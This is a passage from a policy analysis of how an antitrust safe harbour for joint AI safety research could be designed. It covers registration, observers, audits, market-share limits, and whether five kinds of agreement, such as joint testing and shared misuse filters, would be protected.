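A public register could list each project's partners, subject and end date, while the full agreement would go confidentially to the Justice Department and the FTC. Customers and competitors would then know enough to ask questions. Officials could also see how projects overlap, which matters because Duso and his colleagues found the signs of collusion in companies' whole networks of ventures. Five two-company projects are enough to link six developers, which nobody could see from any one agreement.

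Publication might show attackers what developers are worried about, but a short description such as "tests for dangerous biological knowledge" reveals little. Urgent warnings shouldn't have to wait for registration, and companies could report them afterwards as quarterly totals.

An official observer could attend some meetings unannounced, which would be easier to arrange than attending all of them. The observer would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a discussion moves from how accurate a test is to how many hours everyone will spend on it. Some researchers would probably speak less freely in front of an official.

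Audits would make secret agreements riskier, so smaller penalties could deter them. Suppose a secret agreement to limit testing saves a developer $20 million. If the developer has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If audits raise the chance to 40%, a penalty just above $50 million is enough. The agencies should choose the auditors, even if the partners pay for them, because an auditor that depends on the partners for its next contract may overlook problems. The government would have to impose the penalty, since people hurt by a badly tested model may have no claim to antitrust damages.

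The law could expire after seven years, for example, which would force Congress to review how companies had used it. Political disputes could delay renewal, so projects registered before the law expires should keep their protection until they end.

Congress would also have to decide who loses protection after a breach. If every partner lost it, one salesman's email could expose several honest companies to treble damages. If protection were withheld only from the forbidden agreement, a breach would carry no extra penalty, because the safe harbour never covered that agreement. As a compromise, Congress could remove protection for the whole project from the company that broke the rules and from any partner that knew and said nothing, which would give partners a reason to report one another.

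With these conditions, Congress could drop the bill's exclusive-purpose test. A company would instead have to show that it had registered the project, kept the records and used separate staff. A court could check most of that early in a case, so honest companies would have more certainty than under the bill, despite the tighter limits.

### Limits on market share

Congress or the agencies could instead limit the safe harbour by size. ICLE wants the agencies to leave a collaboration alone if the partners together hold no more than 20% of the market, or 25% if they are doing research. It reasons that small partners can't keep prices high for long because their customers would go elsewhere. Partners that grew past the limit would keep their protection for two more years, so that a successful project wouldn't lose it immediately.

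Many leading AI developers would start above the limit, and the two extra years help only companies that start below it. In a market of equally large companies, two could do research together under a 25% limit only if there were at least eight companies in all, and six only if there were at least 24. Companies above the limit could still cooperate under the rule of reason, but with no more certainty than they have now.

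The result also depends on how one defines the market. The same two developers might have 60% of sales of the most capable models but 10% of sales of business software. Their lawyers would have to settle which market applies before the researchers could rely on the safe harbour.

ICLE would set no market-share limit for companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning applies to many safety findings, because knowing how to defeat a model's safeguards doesn't help even a very large company fix prices. ITIF suggests restoring the 2000 guidelines' test, which requires three independent rival research efforts. A collaboration between two or three leading developers could probably meet that test, but one that included all six could not, unless Chinese laboratories counted as rivals.

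Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs start-ups, takes a stricter view. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) recommends that safe harbours depend on market power and industry concentration as well as on what the partners do. That would guard against collusion among the largest developers, but it would exclude the companies that probably have the most important findings to share.

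Market share would be better used to decide how much supervision a project needs. Two start-ups might only have to register their project and obey the basic rules. The three largest developers would also have to admit other companies, accept an observer and pay for audits.

### Five agreements

The table applies the bill and the rules suggested here to five agreements. An agreement outside the safe harbour isn't automatically illegal, because its legality would still depend on ordinary antitrust law.

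| Agreement | Schiff-Banks bill | Research-only safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Protected if the tests concern a covered risk | Protected |
| Shared misuse filter | Protected if it addresses a covered risk | Protected, except for an agreement on how strictly to apply it |
| Common minimum testing period | Protected after notice | Outside |
| Common surcharge for safety costs | Very probably outside | Outside |
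| Promise not to exceed a common safety standard | Outside, unless the companies prove that it served only safety | Outside, and expressly forbidden |

A safe harbour should encourage research such as joint testing of unreleased models. Each developer's clean team could test the other's model and report the flaws to its owner. The testers could tell their own company about a new method or a type of flaw, but not about the rival model's strengths or likely release date. A request for a test could reveal that a launch is near. To avoid this, each developer could submit a version every month, including versions it never plans to sell. Each developer would also have to remain free to release its model before the tests were finished.

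A shared misuse filter might score each request from 0 to 100 for the risk that it will help someone make a biological weapon. The safe harbour would protect developers that build the filter together and compare its mistakes, but not an agreement to block every request that scores above 60. If one developer blocks requests above 60 and another only above 80, a vaccine researcher whose request scores 70 can still use the second model, but she can use neither if both have agreed on 60. ICLE similarly warns that rivals could use AI they train together to coordinate once they deploy it. Under the bill, the developers could avoid the ban on boycotts by describing the common threshold as a limit on use and notifying the Justice Department.

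A common minimum testing period has the best claim to an exception. If all developers promise to test for at least six weeks, none can gain a lead by testing for less, and each can still test for longer. But the promise also prevents them from releasing a finished model before the six weeks are over, so it carries the same legal risk as any other agreed delay. It also gives developers less reason to invent faster tests, because a developer with a reliable ten-day test would still have to wait six weeks. Under a research-only safe harbour, developers could jointly publish evidence of what shorter tests miss. Each could then set its own testing period, or a regulator could set one for everybody.

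A common surcharge is price-fixing, even if all the money pays for safety. Suppose two developers agree to add 50 cents to the price of a million tokens. If safety work costs one of them 20 cents and the other 60, the first makes an extra 30 cents that competition might have forced it to give up. The developers might argue that a higher price limits use and so falls under the bill's delay clause, where the express ban on price-fixing doesn't apply. But they would find it very hard to prove that a charge that raises money served only safety. Congress could remove the argument by extending the ban to both clauses. Partners can pay for joint research with fixed contributions, and each can decide separately whether to raise its prices.

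The safe harbour should never protect a promise not to exceed a common safety standard. Under the bill, developers that agreed to stop testing at 200 hours would have to argue that further testing was itself dangerous. That could be true when a test has a model attack computer systems, but hardly when it asks the model questions about biology. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, arguing that less testing increases the overall risk.

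Companies are unlikely to put such a promise in writing, so an informal understanding should count as a breach too. Developers worried about a dangerous test could still warn one another and share ways to contain the model, and each could then decide for itself whether to run the test.
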